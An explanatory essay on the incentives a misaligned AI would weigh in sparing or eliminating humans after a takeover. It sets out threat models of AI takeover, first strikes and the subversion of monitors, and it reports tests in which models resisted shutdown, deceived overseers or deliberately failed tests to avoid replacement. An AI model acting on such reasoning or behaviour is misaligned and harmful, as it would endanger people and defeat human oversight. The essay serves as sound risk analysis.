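# Small incentives that push a misaligned AI toward eliminating humans

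## Why very small motives could decide whether humans survive

A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI consider whether such systems might carry out a takeover, seizing effectively all power from humans. Most writing on the subject deals with how a takeover could happen and how to prevent one. A narrower question is what would happen afterwards to the people then alive. By some estimates, keeping them alive would take less than a billionth of all the matter and energy the AI could ever reach. Their survival could therefore depend on weak motives, which are reasons worth only a tiny share of those resources to the AI. Some weak motives favour sparing humans, while others favour elimination, the death of all or nearly all living humans, whether the AI intends it or causes it as a side effect.

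*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence, gives the usual definition of a misaligned system, which is one whose goals are not what its designers want them to be. Ryan Greenblatt uses a narrower definition in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). His misaligned AIs go egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans controls them, so a dictator who conquers the world with obedient AI is not included. He also leaves out cases in which AIs gain their power through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour.

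### The argument from indifference

The standard argument that such an AI would kill people doesn't assume it is hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that an AI catastrophe doesn't require consciousness, hatred or an explicit intention to do harm. The best-known short version of the standard argument comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he considers an AI that cares about something else entirely and can do more of it with more resources. He quotes an old line from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

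Human bodies are a small part of what such an AI could use. Plants and animals also store energy. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight supplies in a day, though he warns that he hadn't redone the calculation in years. The AI could use that energy to think faster or to launch its space probes a little sooner. An earlier launch would let the probes reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach.

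The biosphere is tiny compared with the Sun, let alone everything beyond it, but Soares gives two reasons why an AI might not spare it. First, if the AI builds a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that capture much or all of the Sun's light, Earth freezes even if the AI never touches it. Second, the AI can take both the Sun and the biosphere, and if humans mean nothing to it, it will do so as long as the biosphere holds more energy than extracting it would use. Soares adds a separate reason to eliminate humans, which is that after building one superintelligence, they could build a rival to it. The protection humans would have left is like that of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived and which are still around because some people like them.

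The argument also has a mathematical form. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into n regions, each in some state sᵢ, and give the agent a utility function that adds up over the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant, meaning that nothing that happens there changes its score. A "cheap lunch" in that region is a plan that may need resources to start, but doesn't permanently use any up and yields new ones at some step. Solar panels are an example because they return the energy used to make them. Suppose the agent's plan for the other regions leaves region i alone and leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch there. Adding the cheap lunch cannot lower the score in region i, and it takes nothing from the rest of the plan. The extra resources can only widen the agent's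 options elsewhere. So if humans live in region i, the agent has no reason to leave them alone and will often have a reason to interfere with them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not difficult. The theorems are also weaker than the verbal argument. They show that taking the resources does no worse than leaving them, and does strictly better only where the agent has a use for more. In the model, only the final state of the universe counts, so the agent does not value speed for its own sake. The agent also always finds the best plan, so it never overlooks one that uses few resources. The size of the gain makes no difference to whether it acts, so it would pursue a gain of one part in a trillion as surely as a gain of one part in two.

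### How little an AI gains by killing

In a comment replying to Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano focused on how many more resources an AI would get by killing humans. He guessed between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of that gain comes from saving time, because an AI that builds industry at full speed wrecks the human habitat as a by-product. Christiano thought a ruined climate was a more important and more plausible danger than a blocked Sun. He guessed that going slowly enough to keep Earth livable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year". He called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error compared with that delay.

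Nesov (2025) estimates in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that a civilisation starting from Earth could colonise about 4 billion galaxies. One part in a billion of that is four galaxies, and one part in a trillion is about 400 million stars, assuming a hundred billion stars per galaxy. Much depends on whether the AI judges these resources by their absolute amount, which is enormous, or by their share of the total, which is negligible.

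Christiano concluded that if sparing humans requires so few resources, even a tiny preference for their survival or their death would outweigh what an AI would gain by taking what they live on. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's own resources comes to about $100 a year, and that most human societies would pay far more than that to preserve an environment, help aliens, or respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist. This comparison is good evidence that a very small motive could be enough, but much weaker evidence that an AI's odd concerns would include living people. It also applies equally to odd concerns that would harm them. Christiano still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, most likely through war between AIs.

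Greenblatt reaches the same estimate in the Redwood Research notes: a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, which would lose the AIs well under one billionth of what they will ultimately reach. But he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and both men are reasoning about an industrial expansion that nobody has seen. Their agreement gives the estimate some support, but much less than two independent measurements would.

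Soares replied that his post only explains why an AI "truly indifferent" to humans would kill them, and he later added a sentence at the top to clarify this. He also believes that an AI would in fact be indifferent, because he thinks making a highly capable AI care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, but he did not defend that premise in the post. In the comments he conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, though he expected it to build an optimised facsimile, which he does not count as survival. He also would not argue with high confidence against humanity getting a small future on a spare asteroid.

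Another commenter in the thread reasonably objected that limiting the claim to indifferent AIs was not enough. An AI that doesn't value human survival for its own sake might still want living humans for trade or science, or might be unsure how other powerful beings would react to their deaths. If sparing humans takes only a billionth of the AI's resources, even a weak reason of this kind could be enough. An indifferent AI would eliminate humans only if no such reason outweighed what it would give up by sparing them.

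In his replies in the exchange, Soares doesn't dispute Christiano's estimate of how much an AI would give up by sparing humans. He doubts that an AI would have any motive that outweighs that loss. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares still say the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process.

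### What counts as survival

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, in which no humans remain alive, from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term future but may still live in comfort. A lasting AI takeover would disempower humans by definition, but it wouldn't necessarily eliminate them. Nesov expects that AIs would probably spare humans if they kept at least a slight regard for human welfare. He reasons that an AI with an overwhelming advantage can look after humans, and guard against them, using a fraction of the resources it sets aside for them.

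The share of resources an AI would need to keep humans alive depends on the kind of survival. Greenblatt ranks three kinds. Preserving a living Earth, where the AI's industry avoids catastrophic damage to the environment, would take the most, but probably still less than a billionth of resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as uploads, digital copies of their minds, would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. An AI with an extremely small motive to keep humans alive might therefore do so and still destroy everything around them.

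Uploads raise the question of whose view of survival counts. In the Redwood Research notes, uploading someone doesn't count as death if the person consents, or would be fine with it on reflection. Scanning someone against their settled wishes does count as death, and so does changing someone into a very different person without their informed consent. The last condition matters because *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes AIs that preserve humanity only after altering it to suit their own preferences. Nesov raises a harder case in the comments under his post, where a sufficiently stingy AI could give humanity a future but let everyone now living die, by restarting humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

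Sparing humans here means that the people alive at the takeover survive, whether on Earth, in a shelter or in some other form they would accept. Nesov's restart and Soares's facsimile therefore both count as elimination. Elimination is slightly broader than strict extinction because it includes cases where a handful of people survive.

### The comparison an AI would face

Both sides of the dispute between Soares and Christiano fit into one inequality. An AI that has secured its power, and that acts sensibly on its own motives, spares humans if

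v > c + r + a

Each term is a share of the AI's total future resources, that is, of all the matter and energy it could ever reach.

- v is the net value the AI gets from human survival. It takes in whatever the AI cares about for its own sake, plus anything it expects to gain from living humans or to receive from others for keeping them. If the AI would rather have humans gone, v is negative.
- c is the resources and time it forgoes. Delay is probably the largest part. Another part is the sunlight that falls on Earth, which Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, puts at less than a billionth of the Sun's output.
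- r is the expected loss from leaving humans alive: the chance that they still do the AI serious harm after it has taken precautions, multiplied by the size of the harm, plus the price of the precautions.
- a is the cost of noticing the matter and organising it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never do a good job on extremely tiny, cheap priorities that differ from the rest of their work.

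Soares's argument is the case in which v is zero, so any positive sum on the right, however small, means elimination. Christiano argues that the sum is so small that the outcome depends mostly on the sign and size of v.

"Caring a little" about humans can describe AIs that would act differently, and stating v as a share hides this. A commenter under the Redwood Research notes imagines an AI that counts the death of each living human as a loss of 1 and each star put to its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. Eight billion deaths then weigh as much as eight million stars, far more than the solar system is worth to it, and the commenter expects this AI to slow its expansion to keep people alive. But 4 billion galaxies hold something like 4 × 10²⁰ stars, so v is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is fifty times smaller than even a trillionth. By Christiano's estimates of what sparing humans would take, this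 AI lets everyone die. An AI that reserves a fixed share of whatever it owns for human survival, or that simply refuses to kill for gain, would act differently.

The size of r also depends on when the AI decides and whether it has competitors. Before the AI's power is secure, r can be large, and Greenblatt doubts that extremely small motives would prevent many deaths then. Christiano pointed out that when several AIs are racing one another, one that delays by a few days might lose a large part of its holdings, even though the AIs together lose almost nothing.

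Suppose, with invented numbers in parts per trillion, that keeping Earth livable loses the AI 600 through delay and unused resources (c), that its expected loss from leaving humans alive is 150 (r), and that the organising takes 50. The right-hand side is then 800. An AI with v at 1,000, which is one billionth of everything, leaves Earth livable. An AI with v at 500 does not, but if a shelter brings c down to 100, the sum falls to 300 and the AI keeps people alive there. Now suppose that humans, in either setting, have a one-in-a-billion chance of making the AI lose everything. That risk alone puts r at 1,000. The sum is then 1,150 even with the shelter, so both AIs eliminate everyone, although they value human life as much as before.

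## Removing humans so that they cannot build a rival AI

People who survive a takeover could harm the AI themselves, or they could build a second AI that harms it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares treats the second danger as a separate reason for elimination, one that would hold whatever sunlight and biomass were worth. His argument has three premises:

1. Humans who have just built one superintelligence, and whom nobody stops, can build another.
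2. The new superintelligence could be a real problem for the first, even though humans alone could not.
3. Killing everyone is easier than watching everyone, and easier than making all of the AI's infrastructure safe against whatever humans build next.

Soares's conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that no gentler measure, such as taking away people's chips, would work about as well.

Whether an AI with a weak motive to spare people would do so depends on how much easier it would be to kill them. That differs greatly between an AI that is still fighting for control and one that has already won. Greenblatt allows, in notes for Redwood Research, that an AI still fighting might be more likely to keep its power if it killed most people. The AI considered here has already won, runs its own factories and power plants, and faces no army that can threaten it.

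### What humans would need

The builders of the first superintelligence had data centres, a power grid, chip factories and years in which nobody stopped them. After a takeover, the AI owns this infrastructure or can take it.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes how fragile the supply of AI hardware is. GPUs, the processors that run most AI systems, last about five to seven years. Each step in their supply chain depends on a few key organisations spread across the world. Much of the knowledge is held by engineers who learned it through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. AI Impacts is discussing how much an AI would depend on the people it might kill, but the same facts would also make it harder for humans to build a rival AI. If the AI seized a handful of factories and made no chips for humans, most of the GPUs humans still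 had would stop working within a decade. A new supply chain would need thousands of specialists and large plants that are hard to hide.

Better software could greatly reduce these requirements. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent per hour, and asks what would happen if AI merely matched that efficiency. A commenter under Soares's post calculates that at 20 watts each, a million minds as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would use about $1,000 of electricity an hour. One such mind could run in a basement without noticeably raising the building's electricity use.

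Humans don't know how to build anything that efficient, but the AI might. Another commenter in the thread has a model in which algorithms become about a hundred million times more efficient in the six months after AI research is fully automated, though he doesn't take that part very seriously. People who stole such methods could replace a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with a single one. The AI would therefore have to protect its own designs as well as control the chips. It would also have to look for saved copies of earlier models, since running a finished model takes far less computing than training a new one. However, an old model would start far behind, and a copy of the AI that took over might well side with the original.

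So the first premise holds when eight billion people still have an industrial economy and nobody is watching them. Soares himself includes the condition "if left unchecked". One participant in the thread argues that because humans built a first system, they are highly likely to build a second. Building the first shows that humans have the ability, and probably the wish, to build another, but not that they would still have the factories to do it.

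### How much a rival could take

A rival matters to the AI only if it could take or destroy a noticeable share of the AI's total future resources. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* doubts that a human-built rival could. The commenter argues that a superintelligence is far better than humans at building the next superintelligence, so humans who started later, with worse tools, would never catch up unless they had a close alliance with an existing superintelligent AI. The commenter thinks a human-built rival could compete only if intelligence had a ceiling high enough to allow a quick jump to superintelligence but low enough to keep the first AI from pulling far ahead. Another commenter similarly argues that the faster the first AI rises, the smaller the threat from one that humans build later without GPUs, and that an AI would kill everyone purely out of fear of a competitor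 in only a very narrow range of scenarios.

Even under a low ceiling, the rival would match the AI only in design. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov expects a superintelligence to reach the limits of technology long before it finishes colonising the reachable universe. After that, no civilisation has a technological edge, and each holds what it can claim. A human-built rival would start with the matter and energy humans had. Nesov notes that a given amount of matter allows only so much computation, so minds confined to a small allotment can't grow to match the strongest AIs. The rival would stay small unless it escaped the allotment or took control of the AI's machines.

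The later a rival appears, the less the AI has to lose to it. Suppose the AI launches probes at 99% of the speed of light and a rival appears fifty years later. The rival's probes, travelling at the same speed, would never catch the first wave and could compete only for what was left behind. But a radio signal would catch up about 5,000 years after the launch, so a rival that had stolen the probes' control codes could in principle still take nearly everything. The AI could build probes that ignore all orders from home, but then it could no longer correct its own mistakes in them. The share at risk therefore depends less on how clever the rival is than on whether the AI's empire can be controlled from a single point.

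Soares's second premise is much more convincing for an AI that has deliberately stopped improving. Nesov thinks the first AIs able to develop technology without human help may refuse to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe for themselves, which could take decades. In the meantime, they might govern the world while being only moderately more capable than people. A reckless human group could then overtake them by building superintelligence without waiting until it was safe. The AIs would therefore have a strong reason to stop all such projects, including those run by other AIs. Whether they would have to kill anyone to do so depends on what other ways they have to stop the projects.

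### Killing, monitoring, disarming and confining

An AI that chose to kill humans would first replace everything it still got from human workers. It would then have to act too fast for any group to attempt a rival AI in desperation, and afterwards look for survivors. It wouldn't need to find all of them, because a few hundred people in a bunker couldn't manufacture chips. After that, preventing a rival would take almost no further resources, and the chance of humans building one would be close to zero. The AI would also permanently lose anything it valued or expected to gain from living people.

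**Monitoring.** The AI could let people keep their cities and most of their technology while watching them. A commenter in the thread answers Soares by proposing several superintelligent guards for every human. The guards would use little energy compared with the human's metabolism, and they would be copies of systems the AI already used everywhere else.

If each guard used as much power as a human brain, five guards per person would need roughly 100 watts, about as much as a resting human body. Guarding eight billion people would then take 0.8 trillion watts, or about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. A superintelligent guard might need far more power than a brain, but even at a million times as much, the total would be about two billionths of the Sun's output. That is trivial for an AI that expects to own 4 × 10²⁰ stars, but it is more than four times all the sunlight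 that reaches Earth. If the guards' computers were on the ground, their waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable, so the AI would have to keep the sensors and robots on Earth and most of the computers in space.

Soares objects to monitoring more because people would constantly try to subvert it than because of the energy it would use. In a footnote, he asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Extra guards don't help much if they are all copies of one design, because a trick that works on one will work on the rest. A human is unlikely to out-hack a superintelligent guard. Persuading one might be a better hope, since humans allied with an existing AI are the ones who could become competitive. Monitoring would put every person in daily contact with several potential allies. The AI could use guards of different designs, have them check one another, and give none of them access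 to chip factories. Each step should lower the chance of failure, but nobody knows by how much. The commenter is probably right that guards need few resources, but Soares may still be right that they would sometimes fail.

**Disarming.** The AI could take away the technology people would need to build a rival. One commenter suggests destroying all human technology, because eight billion people without it won't build a superintelligence any time soon, but admits that this may be just as bad for most people, who depend on a global supply chain. The world had only about a billion people in 1800, so the policy would probably kill most of those now alive. If it killed nearly all of them, it would be a form of elimination.

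A narrower version looks much better for humans. The AI would confiscate the GPUs, take over the few factories that can make them, and provide computing from its own machines to hospitals, power grids and others that needed it. Farms and cities would carry on. A participant in the thread calls seizing the GPUs very easy and thinks a competitor would then no longer be a serious threat. Someone else replies that a humanity unable to build AI, for any reason other than its own foresight, is almost certainly doomed anyway. That is plausible if the cause is a general collapse, but it doesn't follow if the AI removes one product and leaves the rest of the economy alone. The main weakness of this approach is that a sufficiently efficient program might run on the many ordinary chips in phones and cars, so the AI would still have to keep some watch, though over far fewer things.

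**Confining.** Finally, the AI could move people into a habitat where it owned every machine. The commenter who proposed the guards imagines them also staffing a human "retirement home" and running its technical infrastructure. The habitat would have few exits to watch, nothing important within reach, and a fixed supply of matter and energy, which by Nesov's reasoning limits how powerful anything built inside could become. Confinement also frees the rest of Earth for the AI's industry, so the AI would give up less by keeping people alive. People running as uploads would be even easier to contain, since they could write software only with the computing time the AI allowed them. The drawback is that many people would hate such a life and might not accept it as survival.

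The AI could combine these measures by confining people, denying them advanced chips and guarding them, so a rival would have to get past all three barriers. Soares compares killing people with monitoring alone and with hardening the AI's whole infrastructure. Both are harder than guarding a closed habitat that has no chip factory, so his third premise is weaker than it appears.

### The expected loss in numbers

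The danger of a rival and the price of guarding against it both belong to r, the expected loss from leaving humans alive. Take invented figures first. If unguarded humans have a 1% chance of building a rival that takes a tenth of everything, then

r = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

A thousandth of everything is a million times Christiano's highest figure for the resources an AI would gain by killing humans. No weak motive to spare people could outweigh that, so an AI that had to choose between killing people and ignoring them would kill them.

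Guards change the sum enormously. Christiano guesses, in his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance that humans would seriously inconvenience it. With both figures at their upper limits, and a rival that again takes a tenth,

r = 10⁻⁹ × 0.1 + 10⁻¹² = 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰

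The expected loss is now about ten million times smaller. Of the 101 parts per trillion that remain, the guards account for one and the residual risk for the other hundred. So the risk that is left over can easily exceed the price of guarding, and the size of the gap depends on how much a rival could take:

| Share a rival could take | r without guards, in parts per trillion (1% chance of a rival) | r with guards, in parts per trillion (one-in-a-billion chance) |
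|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 billion | 1,001 |
| A tenth | 1 billion | 101 |
| A thousandth | 10 million | 2 |
| One galaxy | 2.5 | about 1 |
| One star | less than a billionth | about 1 |

If a rival AI could take everything, r is about a billionth even with guards, which is enough to outweigh any weaker motive to spare humans. If a rival could take only a thousandth, r drops to two trillionths. If a rival could seize at most one star, the guards assumed here would use more resources than they could be expected to save, so the AI would do better to leave people unwatched.

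Christiano doesn't derive either figure. His budget for precautions is generous, since a trillionth of all future resources comes to one star for every twenty people alive. The one-in-a-billion chance is much harder to judge. It has to cover the whole time that humans exist. Spread evenly over a million years, it would allow only one chance in a thousand trillion each year. The early years would matter most, because a later rival would find less left to take. No human security system has come close to that record, but none has had guards who were vastly more intelligent than their prisoners.

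An AI that found the remaining risk too high could devote more resources to protection. Suppose a rival could take everything, and each further trillionth of resources cuts the chance of a rival by a factor of ten. The AI would do best to use four trillionths in all, which lowers the chance to one in a trillion and r to five parts per trillion. But if all its precautions share one undiscovered flaw, the extra resources achieve nothing and r stays above 1,000 parts per trillion. Soares's worry about subversion matters most when there is such a flaw. Adding different kinds of barriers, such as distance and a lack of chips, makes a shared flaw less likely than adding more guards does.

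### Rivals from other sources

Killing humans would remove only one source of rivals, since the AI would still face its own successors and perhaps aliens. The commenter who doubts that humans could compete thinks a superintelligence should worry mainly about whether the next generations it builds will keep its goals. Those successors would start with the best designs and already be running the AI's factories and probes, so they would be far more dangerous than anything humans could build.

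Another participant objects that "it's possible to have more than one problem at a time", and the arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose successors bring a 1% chance of losing everything and guarded humans add one chance in a billion. Killing the humans still lowers the AI's risk by roughly one in a billion, about as much as if successors posed no risk. An AI that cares about risks that small therefore still has a reason to kill the humans.

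An AI that defends itself against its own successors would already have most of the defenses it needs against humans. If it wants its goals to last, it must check its machines for changes in their goals, control who can make chips, and make sure that no single system, if taken over, can command the rest. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* assumes that AIs competent and coordinated enough to do this can keep their values stable through all their descendants. For such AIs, a few billion people without chip factories should be easy to guard against, and the additional precautions would take almost no extra resources. If the AIs can't do it, they will probably lose control to their own successors eventually, so killing humans would protect a future they were unlikely to keep. The systems that do the guarding need the same checks, but they would be a tiny fraction of all the minds the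 AI was running.

Defences against aliens would overlap less with defences against a human-built rival. Nesov expects the AI to meet aliens, if they exist, at the borders of its territory and as technological equals, and he expects the outcome to depend on what each side can hold or on an agreement to govern some regions jointly. Defences at a distant border would do little to stop a laboratory on Earth, and they would not be urgent in the first decades after a takeover, when a human-built rival could still take the most. In those decades, humans add a negligible amount to r only if the AI is already policing its own machines closely enough to catch people too.

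## Removing humans so that they cannot interfere

While an AI is still fighting for control, people could stop it without building a rival. They can cut its power, retrain it to have different goals, sabotage its hardware or send soldiers to its data centres. Any of these could deprive the AI of everything it hoped to obtain. If humans have a 10% chance of stopping it for good, the expected loss from leaving them free to act is a tenth of its total future resources. Sparing them might take a billionth of those resources. The expected loss is a hundred million times larger, so no weak motive to spare them could outweigh it.

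The AI's expected loss from human interference shrinks as it gains power, but becomes comparable to the weak motives only when humans' chance of stopping the AI is around one in a billion. So the AI has a strong motive to prevent interference for most of a takeover.

A weak AI has the strongest motive to remove humans, but it would probably lose a fight. Suppose it has a chance k of achieving its goals if it stays quiet and a chance s if it attacks. It gains from attacking only if s is greater than k. If k is 90%, the AI should stay quiet unless an attack is almost certain to work. If engineers plan to delete it tomorrow, k is close to zero, and even a 2% chance of success is worth taking.

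### The argument from certainty

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain how this motive could lead an AI to eliminate humans. An AI can't pursue its goals once someone has turned it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. To make its survival more certain, it might first end its dependence on humans and then make sure they can't disable it. In the extreme case, it would kill everyone to guarantee that humans posed no further threat. Until it could do this, it would have reason to hide its goals and behave as if it were aligned. But if it knew a new version was about to replace it, it might act before it was sure its plan would work.

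Killing humans would guarantee that they never interfere, but this is worth only as much as the risk that remains once they can no longer disable the AI. Suppose that disarmed people have a one-in-a-million chance of regaining control. Killing them is then worth at most a millionth of the AI's future resources. That is still an incentive, but trying to kill eight billion people also carries risks. People facing death would fight harder, and machines might break down with no technicians to repair them. If the attempt raised the AI's chance of defeat by one in 100,000, the expected loss would be at least ten times the expected gain.

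Bengio and his co-authors say only that removing humans to prevent interference "may be rational", and they don't estimate the remaining risk. Their argument is most convincing for an AI that cares only about its own survival and can kill everyone without endangering itself.

### Tests of present models

Researchers can test a small part of this argument by checking whether current models put their own survival ahead of people's. In *ConflictBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 150 simulated conflicts, 51 of which set the model's survival against human safety. In one of these, the model supervises an industrial plant where an explosion threatens the workers inside. It can prevent the explosion only by diverting power in a way that permanently destroys its system. At each step, the model reads a description of the scene, sometimes with a short video, explains its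 reasoning and chooses an action. GPT-5, also one of the models tested, then judged whether each model had consistently put people first. Its verdicts agreed with human ones in 89 of 100 sampled runs.

Each model put people first in 38 to 46 of the 51 scenarios, or roughly 75% to 90%. The researchers then continued those runs, adding pressure that made the sacrifice seem greater and letting the model back out. GPT-5 backed out in 40% of text-only runs and 49% of runs with video, while Qwen-Plus did so in about 2% of text-only runs. Models did much worse when the danger to people was less immediate. In 52 other scenarios, they could deceive their human overseers to avoid consequences such as restriction or replacement, and the share of runs in which they put people first ranged from about 10% to 62%.

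GPT-5 wrote the scenarios, which forced a choice from a fixed list of actions under time pressure, so these figures don't estimate how often a deployed model would let someone die. A model that failed in the plant scenario let workers die to save itself, which is not the same as setting out to kill them. The differences between conditions are more informative, because they show that a model's first decision may change under further pressure. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

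A later test used newer models but measured resistance to human decisions rather than willingness to harm a person. In *SURVIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated human left the model to handle a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, the models resisted in 26.4% of cases, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some only protested and then complied, but in 70% of the cases where a model resisted, the outcome the human needed never happened.

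Models resisted and blocked the outcome in 24% of runs when they faced permanent deletion, but in only 12% when they faced restriction. In another comparison, models deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in only 5% when it would not. Both results fit the idea that an AI with less to lose from human control has less reason to resist it.

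Some of the resistance was about something other than the model's own survival. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot establish the models' actual motives from the reasons the models give. Artificial scenarios can reveal a tendency and what strengthens it, but they are weak evidence about what a far more capable AI would do with a real chance to take over.

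### Why the two sides might make a deal

Even an AI with a good chance of winning a war might do better by negotiating. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies the bargaining model of war, which he takes from the political scientist James Fearon. Two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the war destroys a share d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. These add up to 1 − d, which is less than the whole pot, so a deal can leave both sides better off. Both prefer a deal to war if A's share x satisfies

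p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If two sides are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, fighting is worth 0.4 of the original total to each. Any deal that gives one side between 0.4 and 0.6 of the total, and the other side the rest, is better for both.

Goldstein applies the model to AIs with roughly human-level power. He doesn't think it fits much stronger ones, just as it doesn't fit humans who step on anthills. But under the formula, a deal that lets humans survive is possible even when the odds are very uneven, provided the two sides can agree on the odds and trust each other to keep the deal. If an AI has a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy 1% of the pot, it should be willing to concede up to about 2%. If the pot is the AI's total future resources, that 2% is twenty million times the billionth that keeping people alive might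 take.

Humans and the AI may not agree on each side's odds of winning a war. Suppose each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the pot. Each will then demand at least 0.56 of the pot, and the two demands add up to more than the whole. Goldstein expects disagreements of this kind because benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory, and there have been no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Each side also has a reason to bluff. The AI could demonstrate its abilities, but that might show people what to defend against. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put the human chance of victory at 100%. They would then offer the AI no more than 0.2 of the pot, and the AI would rather fight if it thought its chance of winning was above 25%.

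### Why a shift in power can lead to war

Two sides that agree on today's odds can still go to war if those odds are about to change. In an invented example, the resources available now are worth 1 and those available later are worth 9. A war destroys a fifth of the resources still to come, and the winner keeps the rest permanently. Humans would have a 70% chance of winning today but only a 10% chance later, because the AI is improving.

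- If humans attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6.
- If humans wait, the AI can later insist on at least 0.9 × 0.8 × 9 = 6.48, leaving them at most 2.52. Even if the AI gives them everything available today, they end up with only 3.52.

So humans should attack now, which leaves the AI with an expected value of 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4. Both would prefer a deal that gave humans 6 and the AI 4, but nothing would stop the AI from demanding more once it was stronger. If the AI sees the attack coming, it has a reason to strike first. Suppose surprise raises its chance of winning from 30% to 45%. Striking first is then worth 3.6 to the AI, rather than 2.4. If it could count on humans to leave it alone, it would rather wait and get at least 6.48.

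Goldstein notes that gradual shifts in power are less dangerous, because the two sides may be able to keep adjusting their deal. He worries that AI progress will be sudden, either because new abilities appear abruptly as models grow or because AIs speed up AI research. Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would have little means of making humans keep their side of the deal, and humans would have the same problem if they let the AI improve itself. Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow.

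### Legal rights as a way out

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes conflict more likely. An AI is its owner's property, and a company has good reason to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. If the AI resisted, the authorities would probably side with the company. A misaligned AI should therefore expect humans to shut it down or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a game with illustrative payoffs:

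| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI can attack by doing anything that could stop humans from pursuing their goals. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it, since it already expects humans to shut it down.

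One possible remedy is to give AIs a legal right not to be deleted, while still letting humans make them work. For this to keep the peace, the AI must get more than 1,000 from obeying, and humans must get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Both are possible if attacking a passive opponent yields 5,000 to divide, but not if it yields 3,999, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The AI would also have to trust humans not to repeal the right later.

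Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts could enforce small trades like this, but a contract never to go to war would be worthless because the courts might not survive to enforce it. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

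The result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than a successful attack. Even with patient players, the model has a second stable outcome in which both sides attack because each expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and argue that legal rights could help the two sides settle on cooperation.

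Trade also requires humans to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She gains by paying an accountant $300 instead, because she can earn $500 in that half-hour. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them if its computing time were scarce. But it wouldn't if the energy needed to keep them alive were worth more to it than their work.

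Salib and Goldstein accept that AI rights wouldn't restrain an AI so powerful that it had nothing to fear from humans and nothing to gain from trading with them. In that case, they write, "We are dead either way," but this doesn't follow from their game-theoretic model. Such an AI would have no reason to keep people for their labour, but it would also have little reason to kill them for its own safety, so weak motives could determine whether people survive.

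### Defeating humans without killing them all

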